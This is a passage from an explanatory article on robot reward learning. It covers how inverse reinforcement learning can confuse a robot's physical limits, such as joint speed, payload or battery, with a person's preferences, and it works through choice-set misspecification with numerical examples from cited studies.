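# Inferring what a person wants from a robot while accounting for what the robot can do

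## How robots infer what people want

Reward learning is the branch of robotics and machine learning in which a robot infers from a person's behaviour how that person wants a task done. The robot stores what it infers as a reward function, which scores behaviour by how well it serves what the person wants. Designers can try to write a reward function by hand, but it is hard to write one that leads to the right behaviour every time. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) recounts that this difficulty led researchers to use human behaviour as evidence instead. However, what a person does with a robot depends both on what they want and on what the robot's speed, reach, strength and time allow, and the robot sees only the combined result.

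Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup of coffee across a table with an open laptop on it, and a person slowly guides the arm round the laptop. The reason for the detour is easy to infer, since nobody wants coffee on a keyboard, but the slow pace is harder to interpret. The person may want a full cup to travel slowly, or may have been happy to finish in half the time if the arm's joints could turn faster. If the robot wrongly concludes that the person wanted to go slowly, it will keep moving slowly even after an engineer fits faster motors. If it wrongly attributes the pace to the joints, it will speed up with the new motors and spill the coffee.

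Robots that learn by imitating recorded demonstrations unintentionally copy the pace of the recordings along with the task. According to *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026), demonstrations are slower when people move a robot through a remote-control interface than when they move a handheld gripper, and novice operators hesitate where experienced ones do not. Discarding the slow recordings does little to help. The fastest recordings in DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations, run at 1.5 times the pace of the whole collection, but a robot trained on those alone moved only 1.07 times faster than one trained on everything.

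### States, trajectories and rewards

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines a robot's state as the smallest set of variables that, together with future inputs, determines everything the robot will do next. For an arm, the state is usually the position and velocity of each joint. An action is an input, such as a torque at a motor. The dynamics describe how actions change the state, and they differ between robots. For example, the same torque swings a light arm further than a heavy one. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish, so a limit on the robot's speed makes some trajectories impossible.

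To score a trajectory, the usual method describes it with a few numbers, called features, and adds them up with a weight on each. For the coffee cup the sum might be:

reward = w₁ × (distance from the laptop) + w₂ × (closeness to the table) + w₃ × (time taken)

A large positive w₁ means the person cares a lot about the laptop. A negative w₃ means they dislike waiting, and a positive w₃ means they prefer the robot to move the cup slowly. The weights represent the person's preferences, and no term in the sum describes the robot's motors.

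### From behaviour back to a reward

Whereas reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores well under a given reward, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that the behaviour it is given is good and searches for the reward. Gammelli and colleagues describe most IRL methods as iterative. In a typical version, the robot guesses the reward weights, computes the best trajectory it could follow under that guess, and compares that trajectory's features with those of the person's. If its path passes close to the laptop and the person's stayed thirty centimetres away, the robot increases the weight on distance and plans again. It stops when the two sets of features roughly agree. The robot's body affects the planning step, because the best trajectory under any guess depends on which trajectories the dynamics permit.

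Inferring what a person wants can help a robot handle situations the person never demonstrated, though copying their movements directly would be simpler. The textbook gives the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly and has seen an expert drive a few routes. If it copies the turns, it can fail at an intersection the expert never visited, but if it learns that the expert favours roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, it can plan its own route. Gammelli and colleagues add that the best way of acting for the expert may not be the best for a robot with different dynamics, shape or capabilities. They mention only as a possibility that a learned reward might carry over from one robot to another.

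### Demonstrations, corrections and comparisons

In a demonstration, the person guides or steers the arm through the whole task. In a correction, the robot moves on its own and the person pushes it off its path. In a comparison, the robot shows two motions and the person picks one, which takes little effort but gives the robot less information each time.

Corrections are the evidence in the experiment that resembles the coffee case most closely. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, had a seven-jointed arm carry a cup along a path that passed over a laptop, and asked participants to guide it away. Their robot bends its planned path smoothly to fit the push, treats the bent path as what the person intended, and updates its weights:

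new weights = old weights + α × (features of the bent path − features of the planned path)

where α sets the size of the step. The robot then replans the rest of the motion. Against an arm that yielded to each push and then returned to its old plan, the learning arm needed less force and less interaction time, and it came closer to the desired path. On a seven-point scale, participants rated its understanding of the task at 5.10, against 1.70 for the other arm, though they found it no more predictable. These are early results from ten people, all with technical backgrounds, and the experimenters chose the desired path themselves and showed it to the participants in advance. The robot also had only one weight to learn in each task, the one on the feature at stake. However slowly a participant moved the arm, it could conclude nothing about pace.

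A push usually changes more than one thing. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that dragging an arm away from a laptop also changes its distance from the table edge, the length of its path and its posture, and that any of the changes could be the reason for the push. Losey and colleagues had already encountered this problem and tried letting the robot update only the feature that the push changed most. In a simulation where the person kept mistakenly pulling the cup towards their own body, this cut the average number of time steps with a correction from 5.24 to 3.56. With real users, it helped when two features needed correcting, but when only one did, the ordinary update learned the right height above the table more accurately.

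Ngui and colleagues instead replay the same robot motion while the person moves objects in a virtual scene until the motion becomes acceptable, so only the moved object can explain the edit. In a scene with a cup beside the laptop, one of the models trained on these edits could identify which of the two objects to avoid, while none of the models trained on arm corrections could. The researchers made the edits themselves and have yet to run a user study. For the coffee cup, the method would determine the route but not the speed, since the motion is the same before and after the edit.

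Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, treat a correction as showing only that the person liked the corrected motion better than what the robot was about to do. The corrected motion need not be their ideal. They tested this on 876 corrections from 120 people, a much broader base than the 2021 study. Comparing the corrected motion with the motion it replaced was especially good for inferring the person's goal. The timing of interventions was also informative, and a model that learned from the robot's behaviour just before them forecast corrections well. Under this approach, a slow detour round the laptop shows that the person preferred it to a path over the keyboard, but not that they preferred it to a quick detour.

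### The noisy-choice model

People slip, tire and lose interest, so a robot cannot assume that each choice is the best one. The standard remedy is to assume that better options are more likely. Write r(c) for the reward of option c, and call the options among which the person was choosing the choice set. Then

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set, including c itself. The numerator grows steeply with the reward of the chosen option. The denominator measures that option against everything else the person could have done.

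The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, so a choice carries no information. As β grows, the person comes closer to always picking the best one. If a slow detour is worth 1 to someone and a quick route is worth 0, they choose the detour 62% of the time with β = 0.5 and 88% of the time with β = 2. Jeon and colleagues justify the formula by showing that it assumes the least about someone whose choices fall, on average, a fixed amount short of the best.

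Researchers interpret β in different ways. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) treats it as the person's skill, which the robot infers together with the weights. Newer work gives each feature its own β to represent attention. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), these values differ between a person's first demonstrations and those given after the robot points out a neglected feature. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) sets them separately for each comparison, with zero meaning that the person ignored the feature. None of these versions of β is a natural way to represent a robot's physical limits, because a low β describes a person whose choices are inconsistent, whereas a limit such as a slow arm is the same every time.

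To get from choices to preferences, the robot runs the formula backwards with Bayes' rule. It starts with a belief about which rewards are plausible and multiplies the probability of each by the probability that a person with that reward would have made the observed choice. It then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) × P(r)

Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the person wants the cup to go slowly (slow worth 1, quick worth 0) or quickly (the reverse), and that β is 2. After the robot watches one slow detour, its belief that the person wants slowness rises from 50% to 88%, and after a second, to 98%. Now suppose the arm has only one speed. The choice set then contains only one option for pace, so the formula gives that option probability 1 whatever the person wants, and the belief stays at 50% after any number of demonstrations. In this model,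 the inference therefore depends on which options the robot includes in the denominator. If it includes a quick detour that the arm can't make, it will mistake the arm's limit for the person's preference.

### One model for many kinds of evidence

The options in the formula need not be demonstrations. Jeon and colleagues showed that the formula covers most of the kinds of feedback researchers had used until then, provided one specifies, for each kind, the choice set and the robot motion that each option stands for.

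| Evidence | Choice set | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two motions shown | Itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | Itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The planned path, smoothly bent to fit the push |
| Switching off | Switching off, or doing nothing | Halting where the robot is, or carrying on as planned |
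| Spoken instruction | Every instruction the person could have given | The trajectories that comply with it |

Switching a robot off has no score by itself, but the scheme treats it as a choice the person made instead of letting the robot continue. The choice shows that the person would rather have the robot stand still than finish what it was about to do.

Because every kind of evidence yields a probability for the same reward, the robot can multiply these probabilities to combine the evidence, as long as the observations are independent given the reward. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, also combine all three kinds of physical feedback. The best kind to ask for depends on how much feedback the robot already has. In the small test environments of Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were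 the best choice early on and comparisons later. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, found a similar pattern in a grid world. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards most, because each one shows that the person prefers it to many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow them most, because they can rank any two trajectories, including poor ones that no one would demonstrate.

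A weakness of the scheme, which Jeon and colleagues acknowledge, is that the robot has to assume a choice set when it learns from a demonstration. In a comparison, it knows the choice set because it showed the person both motions. The set of trajectories a person could have demonstrated is different for a slow arm than for a fast one.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even with the right choice set, behaviour seldom singles out one reward. If every weight is zero, all behaviour is equally good, so whatever the person did was optimal. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, make the same observation about a reward that is constant everywhere. They work with the whole set of rewards that fit, which can only shrink as more demonstrators join. Scale is also ambiguous, because doubling all the weights and halving β leaves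 every probability in the noisy-choice model unchanged. Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can be consistent with several rewards when the trajectories possible there do not vary in every feature that matters. For example, feedback on an arm with only one speed cannot show what pace the person prefers. A speed limit can also produce the same slow path as a strong dislike of speed.

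### Three open questions

Few studies address the coffee cup problem directly, and much of the relevant research comes from related work on choice sets, inferring unstated constraints, teaching, and transferring skills between robots. The problem raises three questions. Can a robot separate a person's preferences from its own limits using only behaviour that both have shaped? If so, do people understand the robot better when it separates them, so that someone watching the slow cup can tell whether to ask for more speed or a better arm? And do preferences learned on the slow arm still hold when a faster arm takes over?

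## Preferences, limits and rules

To answer any of these questions, a robot's designers have to say which parts of its behaviour come from the person and which from the machine. A preference is the outcome a person wants from a task, or the way they want it done, whichever robot does it. A limit is something the robot cannot do because of its body, its controller, its energy or the time available. A rule is something the robot could do but the person forbids.

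Write ξ for a trajectory and r for the person's reward function. The best behaviour for that person on that robot is the trajectory that solves

maximise r(ξ), subject to g(ξ) ≤ 0 for every limit g, and h(ξ) ≤ 0 for every rule h

For example, if the arm's top speed is 0.2 metres per second, g(ξ) is the highest speed along the trajectory minus 0.2. The functions r and h come from the person and g comes from the robot, so only g should change when an engineer replaces the arm.

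Limits and rules are both written as constraints, so nobody can tell them apart from the formula alone. Preferences look different because the robot can trade one against another. If taking the cup over the laptop carries a penalty of 10 points and arriving sooner earns 11, the robot will go over the laptop. If the person has made it a rule that the cup stays away from the keyboard, the robot won't take that route, however much time it would save.

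### A test for limits

We can test whether a robot's limit affected a demonstration by asking whether the person, with the same reward function, would want a more capable robot to behave differently. If they would want a faster arm to move the slow cup differently, the arm's speed limit shaped the demonstration. Otherwise, the person chose that pace and the limit had no effect on it. Engineers call a constraint active when the behaviour reaches the limit it sets. A limit that is never active can be left out without changing the best behaviour.

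The detour round the laptop is different, because the arm could already cross the keyboard. The robot still has to find out how strongly the person objects. The objection is a preference if they would accept the crossing to save a minute, and a rule if they would refuse no matter what it saved.

Robots that take spoken orders need a similar distinction when they explain a refusal. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, list five conditions for accepting an order: the robot knows how to do it, is physically able to, can do it right now, has a role that obliges it to obey, and would break no norm by obeying. The first two conditions concern limits, and the last two concern rules. Timing can be a limit or a matter of someone's priorities, since a busy robot could often drop what it is doing.

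In their proof-of-concept demonstration, a person ordered a small humanoid robot at the edge of a surface to walk forward. The robot replied that it could not, because there was no support ahead. It was physically able to walk, and did so once the person promised to catch it. The word "cannot" is therefore a poor guide to whether a robot has a physical limit, such as a missing leg, or is following a rule that a promise can lift.

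A user cannot lift some of the rules a robot follows. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) sort a machine's reasons for refusing by whether the user should be able to overrule them. Nobody can overrule a refusal caused by an empty battery. A passenger who accepts liability may insist on an illegal U-turn. But the user may not overrule a refusal that protects bystanders, even though the machine could go ahead.

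### Kinds of limit

| Limit | Example | Mathematical form |
|---|---|---|
| Joint range | The elbow stops turning at 150° | q_min ≤ q ≤ q_max for each joint angle q |
| Reach | The top shelf is too far away | Some permitted set of joint angles must put the hand at the target |
| Force and payload | The arm cannot hold a full kettle at full stretch | −τ_max ≤ τ ≤ τ_max for the torque τ at each joint |
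| Top speed | The joints turn too slowly for a quick detour | −v_max ≤ v ≤ v_max for each joint's speed v |
| Missing skill | The robot has no way of opening a fridge | Every action in the plan must be in the robot's set of actions |
| Battery | The charge runs out halfway | Power, summed over the trip, ≤ stored energy |
| Planning horizon | The planner looks only ten steps ahead | Maximise the reward over steps 0 to 10, ignoring the rest |
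| Deadline | The glue sets in 90 seconds | Duration ≤ 90 s |

The payload figures in the table are simplified, because the weight an arm can carry depends on its posture. The motors have to accelerate the arm, overcome friction, and hold up both the arm and its load, so a weight that is easy to carry close to the base may be too much at full stretch. Manufacturers usually publish a single figure, based on the worst case. In *Dynamics-Compliant Trajectory Diffusion for Super-Nominal Payload Manipulation*, Pasricha, Koh and colleagues (2025) trained a model to plan motions within the joint limits of an arm with a nominal capacity of 3 kg. At three times that load, 67.6% of the workspace was still accessible. Companies still treat the published figures as hard limits because their warranties require it.

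A joint can sometimes deliver more than its rated torque. In *HLO-AMP* (2026), a humanoid robot picked up and carried 7 kg with three joints above their rated torque, including the waist at 116% of its rating.

Engineers also build their own caution into the constraint. Cui, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility Distance Fields for Heterogeneous Constraints in Robot Configuration Space*, require that, for an arm at rest, every joint satisfies

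τ_max − (torque needed to hold the arm and its load) > ε

where ε is torque kept in reserve for movement and disturbances. The maximum τ_max describes the robot, but a person chooses ε. Their example is the UR5e, an arm with a 5 kg rating. With no reserve, no posture breaks the constraint until the load reaches about 12 kg. With a reserve of 22 newton-metres, some postures break it from about 3.5 kg. A designer who wants to know what the arm could have done should therefore check how much of the "limit" is physics.

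Knowing which limit the arm is closest to reaching also helps. A margin in newton-metres can't be compared with one in radians, so Cui and colleagues measure how far the joints would have to turn to violate each constraint, and take the smallest distance.

The planning horizon limits the robot's computation rather than its movement. A softer version of this limit multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, ten points five steps away count as 5.9. With γ = 0.5, they count as 0.3, so the robot would choose one point now instead. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, study experts who share one reward function and behave differently only because their discount factors differ.

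The same γ can also describe a person. In an example from Yao and colleagues, doctors who take patients off ventilators more aggressively have a small discount factor, because they prioritise immediate changes in the patient's state. γ can also be a setting of the learning algorithm. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes an analysis showing that, when demonstrations are few, a shorter horizon helps the learned reward generalise to new states. A designer therefore has to check what γ represents in a given model.

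### What sets the pace

Four things can lengthen or shorten a motion, and only two of them come from the person. Suppose a wheeled robot has to carry coffee 12 metres to a desk.

| Influence | In the example | Form | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 0.5 metres per second | Duration ≥ 12 / 0.5 = 24 s | Robot |
| Deadline set by the battery | 9,000 joules left, at a steady 300 watts | Duration ≤ 9,000 / 300 = 30 s | Robot |
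| Deadline set by the person | A call starts in 30 seconds | Duration ≤ 30 s | Person |
| Impatience | Every second of waiting is unwelcome | w₃ × duration, with w₃ negative | Person |

Faster wheels would cut the robot's minimum trip time of 24 seconds, and a bigger battery would allow a gentler trip. Neither change would delay the call or make the person happier to wait. The person's deadline is a rule because the robot could arrive late but must not, while impatience is a preference. A 30-second trip is consistent with either the person's deadline or the battery's, and a designer who forgets about the battery can mistake its deadline for impatience.

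Recorded demonstrations also reflect the operator's habits, and *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* shows one way to handle habits and limits separately. The model learns a pace from people moving a handheld gripper, and that pace may exceed the robot's velocity, acceleration or torque limits. The robot's controller treats the pace as an upper bound and slows down only where one of these limits requires it. When the handheld gripper differs from the robot's, the researchers speed up the arm but keep the robot's gripper at its original pace, because the gripper's mechanism, not the demonstrator, sets that pace.

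People can also have preferences about speed itself, disliking movement that is too fast or too slow. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) simulates robots that scratch, feed and wash a person who has a preferred range of speed and of contact force. A separate preference reward, worth 40% to 50% of the maximum reward per step, covers these ranges. The simulation specifies the robot's motor torques and the person's tremors and weak joints separately from this reward.

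### Hard cases

**Wear on the motors.** Pasricha and colleagues report that joints run hotter under heavy loads. Suppose an owner asks for slower motion to spare the motors. This is a preference, because the arm can already go faster and the owner is weighing speed against a repair bill. The owner would ask for more speed if the motors never wore out, but the test is about options the robot lacks. How much the owner minds the bill stays the same on any robot, while the wear that a given motion causes has to be worked out for each one. If the motor would burn out before the lift was finished, that would be a limit. The preference may also belong to someone other than the user. In an example from Slavkovik and colleagues, a robot taxi refuses to drive off-road because it would damage itself, and they ask whose machine it is to damage.

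For safety, a manufacturer may use software to cap an arm at a quarter of the speed its motors could reach. The cap is the manufacturer's rule, but it works as a limit for a user who cannot switch it off, so designers should treat it as a limit when they infer the user's reward. When they transfer that reward to a new robot, they should treat the cap as a rule and check whether the reason for it still applies. A payload rating that the user could exceed, but respects to keep the warranty, is a rule at both stages.

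Briggs and Scheutz suggest that a robot that lacks a skill should also work out whether it could learn it, from whom, and how long that would take relative to the person's deadline. If a robot cannot open the fridge today but could learn to by tomorrow, and the person is happy to wait until then, opening the fridge belongs in the choice set.

**A person may ask for less because the robot is weak.** Someone who knows that an arm can lift only one bag of shopping asks it to bring one. The arm may carry that bag easily, but its limited strength still shaped the request, because the person would have asked a stronger arm for both bags. If the person is wrong and the arm could lift both, their belief about the robot shaped the request. Some training methods deliberately lead people to adapt to the robot's limits. In *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*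 (2026), people demonstrate motions with a device mounted on the hand and get feedback on whether a real robot could execute them. The feedback steers them towards motions that fit the robot, though their hands may be capable of more.

### Required and desired behaviour

Designers often separate what a plan must do from what would be nice. In *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* (2024), Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues argue that a single reward function mixes the two up. They use a planning language in which a designer specifies a goal and the robot's possible actions, with the conditions and effects of each. Required behaviour goes into the goal as a hard constraint. For example, a tidying robot must clear all the small objects from the floor. Desired behaviour, such as the order in which the robot picks things up, becomes a soft constraint, which the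 person would like the plan to satisfy but will give up if it takes too much effort or conflicts with something else. The robot knows the hard constraints in advance and has to learn only the soft ones.

The researchers tested the learning step in Habitat 2.0, a simulator of home interiors, where a robot set a table. Simulated users differed in how they wanted the cupboards and other receptacles left, how many of these the robot should operate, and the order of the sub-tasks. Each user compared ten pairs of complete motions, and a neural network predicted all three preferences from the answers. An answer, like a push on the robot's arm, can have several explanations, so they trained some of the networks to predict probabilities for each preference.

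When users never made mistakes, the best network got all three preferences right 72% of the time, compared with 90% for a baseline that picked at random among the preferences consistent with every answer. When users chose by the noisy-choice model, the best network beat the baseline. It scored 65% against 53% at β = 10, but only 22% against 7% at β = 1, which the researchers call a typical noise level. These are early results, and no real people took part.

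In this scheme, both the required and the desired behaviour come from the person, while the robot's abilities are represented separately in the list of actions. If the robot cannot open the fridge, the list has no action for opening it. As a result, the effects of a limit can be learned as preferences. For example, a user might always pick the motion with the fewest cupboard doors because this robot takes half a minute over each one. The network would learn a soft constraint against operating cupboards, even though the same user would not mind a new robot using them if it opened each door in a second.

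The two distinctions cut across each other:

| | Must hold | Can give way |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on the person | The plates end up on the table | The cupboards end up closed |
| Depends on the robot | The arm cannot reach the top shelf | Fast motion wears out the motors |

Other systems also show that a hard constraint need not be a limit on what the system can do. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets people write their own constraints for plans made by a language model and label each one hard or soft. Someone cooking for a guest with a gluten sensitivity has a hard constraint on ingredients and a soft one on the shape of the pasta, and neither depends on what the planner can do.

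*Coloring Between the Lines* (Silver, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) turns personal wishes into hard constraints. Its feeding robot starts from plans that its arm can carry out without collisions and keeps those that suit the person, for example by not blocking their view of the television. In a web study with 60 participants, people preferred its choices to those of a version without personalisation at every meal after the first. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that a wish for the robot to move as fast as possible fits a cost function better than a constraint. In one of their simulations, the learned personal constraints also include how far a person in bed can reach to take a book, which is a physical limit rather than a wish.

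*In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) makes the published distinction closest to the one between limits and preferences. It contrasts physical constraints, which designers usually write down in advance because they are universal, with personal preferences, which a robot has to learn from people's instructions and adjustments. For example, a person might want the robot to lay everything flat when it tidies a table, instead of stacking things. Many of the paper's physical constraints would apply to any robot. For instance, nothing can go into a closed container, and a badly built pile collapses. But payload limits differ between arms, so a designer who carries a preference from one robot to another still has to write down what each robot cannot do.

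## What happens when the robot's limits are left out

If a designer leaves the robot's limits out of the model, the noisy-choice formula treats every motion the robot cannot perform as an option the person turned down. In a 2017 essay on inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans wrote that if we wrongly believe an agent could have taken an action, we may infer that it places a high value on not taking it.

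### Taking impossible motions out of the sum

The remedy is to remove the impossible motions before adding up the denominator. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this with an indicator, written 1(ξ), which equals 1 if the robot can carry out trajectory ξ and 0 if it cannot:

P(ξ | r) = exp(β · r(ξ)) · 1(ξ) / Σ exp(β · r(ξ′)) · 1(ξ′)

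An impossible trajectory gets probability zero and adds nothing to the sum, whatever the person wants. A huge penalty on high speed would give almost the same numbers, but it would be part of the reward function, where it would look like the person's own dislike of speed.

Scobee and Sastry give the example of a general model of cars that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². For one car on one road, the law forbids speeds above 100 km/h, and the car's engine cannot accelerate it faster than 4 m/s². The first limit is legal and the second is physical, but the indicator is 0 for exceeding either.

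Scobee and Sastry delete from each state the actions that break a constraint. If that leaves a state with no actions, they also delete every action that is certain to lead there, and they repeat this until nothing changes. For an arm with a heavy load, the procedure would remove postures in which the motors cannot hold the load, and then the movements that end in those postures. Other limits apply to a whole sequence of actions. For example, a battery that lasts 30 seconds rules out trips that take too long. *X-MEN* (2022), a method for IRL with constraints known in advance, covers constraints that deleting single actions cannot express.

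Many methods model a demonstration as a series of small choices instead of one choice among whole trajectories. Larian and colleagues give the probability of each action a in state s as

P(a | s, r) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, b))

where the sum runs over every available action b, and Q(s, a) is the total reward from taking action a and then acting as well as possible. A limit affects this formula in two places. The designer has to drop impossible actions from the sum, and also has to calculate Q for a robot that will still have the limit at later steps. Otherwise the model assumes that a slow arm can make up lost time further on.

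*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a learner with the wrong dynamics may infer a reward that leads to different behaviour from the true one. This holds for nearly all the usual models of how people act on a reward, and it matters here because many of a robot's limits are part of its dynamics. Behaviour depends on the average reward of each action over the states it might lead to, so the learner cannot distinguish two rewards with the same averages. If it computes those averages with the wrong probabilities, it can confuse rewards whose true averages differ. A wrong discount factor, which amounts to a wrong planning horizon, causes a similar failure. The theorem shows that such mistakes are possible but does not estimate how common or how large they are.

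### A slow arm passing a person

Suppose a robot arm has to carry something past a person sitting at a table. There are three possible motions, but the arm's joints are too slow for one of them.

| Motion | Duration T | Clearance d | Can the arm do it? | Reward 1: −0.25T + 5d | Reward 2: 0.25T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: quick and close | 4 s | 0.2 m | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| B: slow and wide | 8 s | 0.6 m | Yes | 1 | 2 |
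| C: quick and wide | 4 s | 0.6 m | No | 2 | 1 |

Someone with reward 1 dislikes waiting and values clearance. Someone with reward 2 likes slow motion. The robot initially assigns the two rewards equal probability, and β is 1. The person demonstrates B.

With the true choice set, A and B, the formula gives

P(B | reward 1) = e¹ / (e⁰ + e¹) = 0.73

P(B | reward 2) = e² / (e¹ + e²) = 0.73

Both rewards explain the demonstration equally well, so the robot's belief stays at 50:50. Now suppose the designer forgets the speed limit and includes C:

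P(B | reward 1) = e¹ / (e⁰ + e¹ + e²) = 0.24

P(B | reward 2) = e² / (e¹ + e² + e¹) = 0.58

Under reward 1, C is the best motion, so a person with that reward should seldom choose B. Under reward 2, B is still the best. After one demonstration of B, the robot's belief that the person likes slow motion rises to 0.576 / (0.576 + 0.245) = 0.70. It reaches 0.85 after a second demonstration and 0.93 after a third. All of this confidence comes from comparing B with C, a motion the person could never have shown. When the model includes the limit, the robot is as unsure after three demonstrations as it was at the start, which is correct because the demonstrations don't distinguish the two rewards.

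Steinhardt and Evans simulated a similar build-up of false confidence, caused by leaving procrastination out of the model of the person. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last one. A model that assumes she plans perfectly is very confident after six days that she doesn't care about the task, but a model that allows for procrastination never becomes confident of that.

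The mistake about the slow arm is easy to miss, because both rewards lead the robot to choose B over A. A designer who tests the robot on the task it learned from will see it do exactly what the person showed. Steinhardt and Evans describe an extreme version, in which someone does a boring job for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring jobs predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time.

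The error matters once the options change, either because a faster arm takes over or because the same arm makes a different trip. On a shorter trip, the slow arm might manage a clearance of 0.6 m in either 4 or 8 seconds. A robot that is 70% sure of reward 2 expects 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3 from the 4-second pass and 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.7 from the 8-second one, so it goes slowly, even if the person hates waiting. A robot whose belief is 50:50 expects 1.5 from each and has a good reason to ask the person.

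### Asking about the remaining doubt

The robot can learn which reward the person has by asking them to choose between the quick wide pass and the slow wide one. Someone with reward 1 would choose the quick pass 73% of the time, and someone with reward 2 would choose it 27% of the time. Asking the person to compare A with B would not help, because they would choose B with probability 0.73 under either reward. The robot can perform both wide passes on a shorter trip, or show C as an animation. If the person picks the quick pass three times, the robot's belief in reward 1 rises from 50% to 95%. A robot that ignored the limit while watching three demonstrations would start out 93% sure that the person likes slowness. The same three answers would lower that only to 39%, and a robot that sure is less likely to ask at all.

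*Robots That Know What to Ask* tested three ways for a Franka arm to ask twelve people for extra demonstrations of carrying a mug. The robot either named the feature it was unsure about, acted out what it had learned so far before asking, or simply asked. When it named the feature, the learned reward improved by 0.021 on a normalised scale. With the other two requests, the reward got worse by 0.016 and 0.018. These effects are small, and the experimenters made sure that the robot always named the right feature.

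Outside the user study, the method picks the feature by measuring how much each one varies between demonstrations. Little variation suggests that the person was paying attention to the feature, and wide variation suggests that they may have neglected it. A speed limit could make this measure misleading, because if every demonstration on a slow arm takes about the same time, the person will seem to have controlled the pace carefully. But the method judges variation against simulated motions, so a designer could prevent this mistake by building the speed limit into the simulation.

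### Mild errors and reversed ones

Two studies from 2020 examined wrong choice sets directly. Both are about what the person could have done, and their experiments are small.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye, without noticing a cheaper packet that held more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging and high prices. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that uneven attention can also reverse a ranking learned from comparisons.

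Freedman and colleagues classify the errors by whether the person could have chosen the best option in the two sets combined, and by whether the robot's assumed set leaves out options the person had, includes options the person lacked, or does both. They ignore cases where the person does something outside the robot's set, because the robot would detect at once that its set was wrong and could fall back on safe behaviour.

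One experiment measured the damage done when a robot is wrong about a person's choice set, meaning the paths available to that person. It simulated a robot crossing four 20 × 20 grids containing lava, with a reward that had weights on touching lava, reaching the goal and each step taken. Each type of error was tested on 24 random pairs of choice sets, one true and one wrong. The simulated person picked the best path in the true set, and the robot inferred the weights from that choice twice, assuming each set in turn. Regret is how much reward the robot loses by acting on the inference that assumed the wrong set instead of the one that assumed the true set, so a negative number means that the error helped.

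| Could the person choose the best option? | Robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | Wrong in both directions | −0.001 |
| No | Too large | 0.228 |
| No | Wrong in both directions | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero for every type, so the wrong set often made no difference to what the robot did. The large mean in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst being 24.7. In one example, the person had only bad paths to choose from and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set contained that path along with shorter ones that touched less lava, so the person's choice looked like the worst available. The robot concluded that the person wanted long paths and lava, when they wanted the opposite.

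Forgetting a speed limit makes the robot's set too large. If the person in the slow-arm example has reward 1, the error is harmful, because their best option is C, which they could not show. If they have reward 2, their best option is B, and the error helps by pushing the robot towards the right answer faster than the evidence justifies. The designer can't know which case applies without already knowing what the person wants. If the designer also overlooks A, the robot's set becomes B and C, which includes an option the person can't show and omits one they can. B is now the worst option in the set under reward 1. One demonstration raises the robot's belief in reward 2 to 0.73, and three raise it to 0.95.

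Freedman and colleagues also prove that errors can cancel out on average. This requires that the person would pick the same option from either set, and that each pair of sets is as likely as the same pair swapped. Swapping the sets then turns every loss into an equal gain, which is why the first two rows of the table mirror each other. Forgotten limits generally meet neither condition. Someone with reward 1 would choose C if the arm allowed it, so their choice can depend on the set. Forgetting a limit can only make the robot's set larger, so the swapped pair doesn't occur.

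In a fifth grid, the researchers replaced the random sets with one based on a plausible human habit of considering only paths that end at the goal. A path that avoided the lava didn't end there, so the person demonstrated a long one that touched lava. The robot assumed the person had considered and rejected the lava-free path, and it ended up with a regret of 0.666.

### Assuming too much or too little

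Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers who are unsure should make the set of options the robot assumes the person had too large, since this makes the worst type of error less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. They imagine a person who uses a joystick to teach an assistive arm to carry coffee upright but cannot avoid spilling at least three quarters of it. If the robot assumes that the person could have shown anything from a full cup to an empty one, it infers that the person wanted to spill coffee, because most of those alternatives spill less than the demonstration did.

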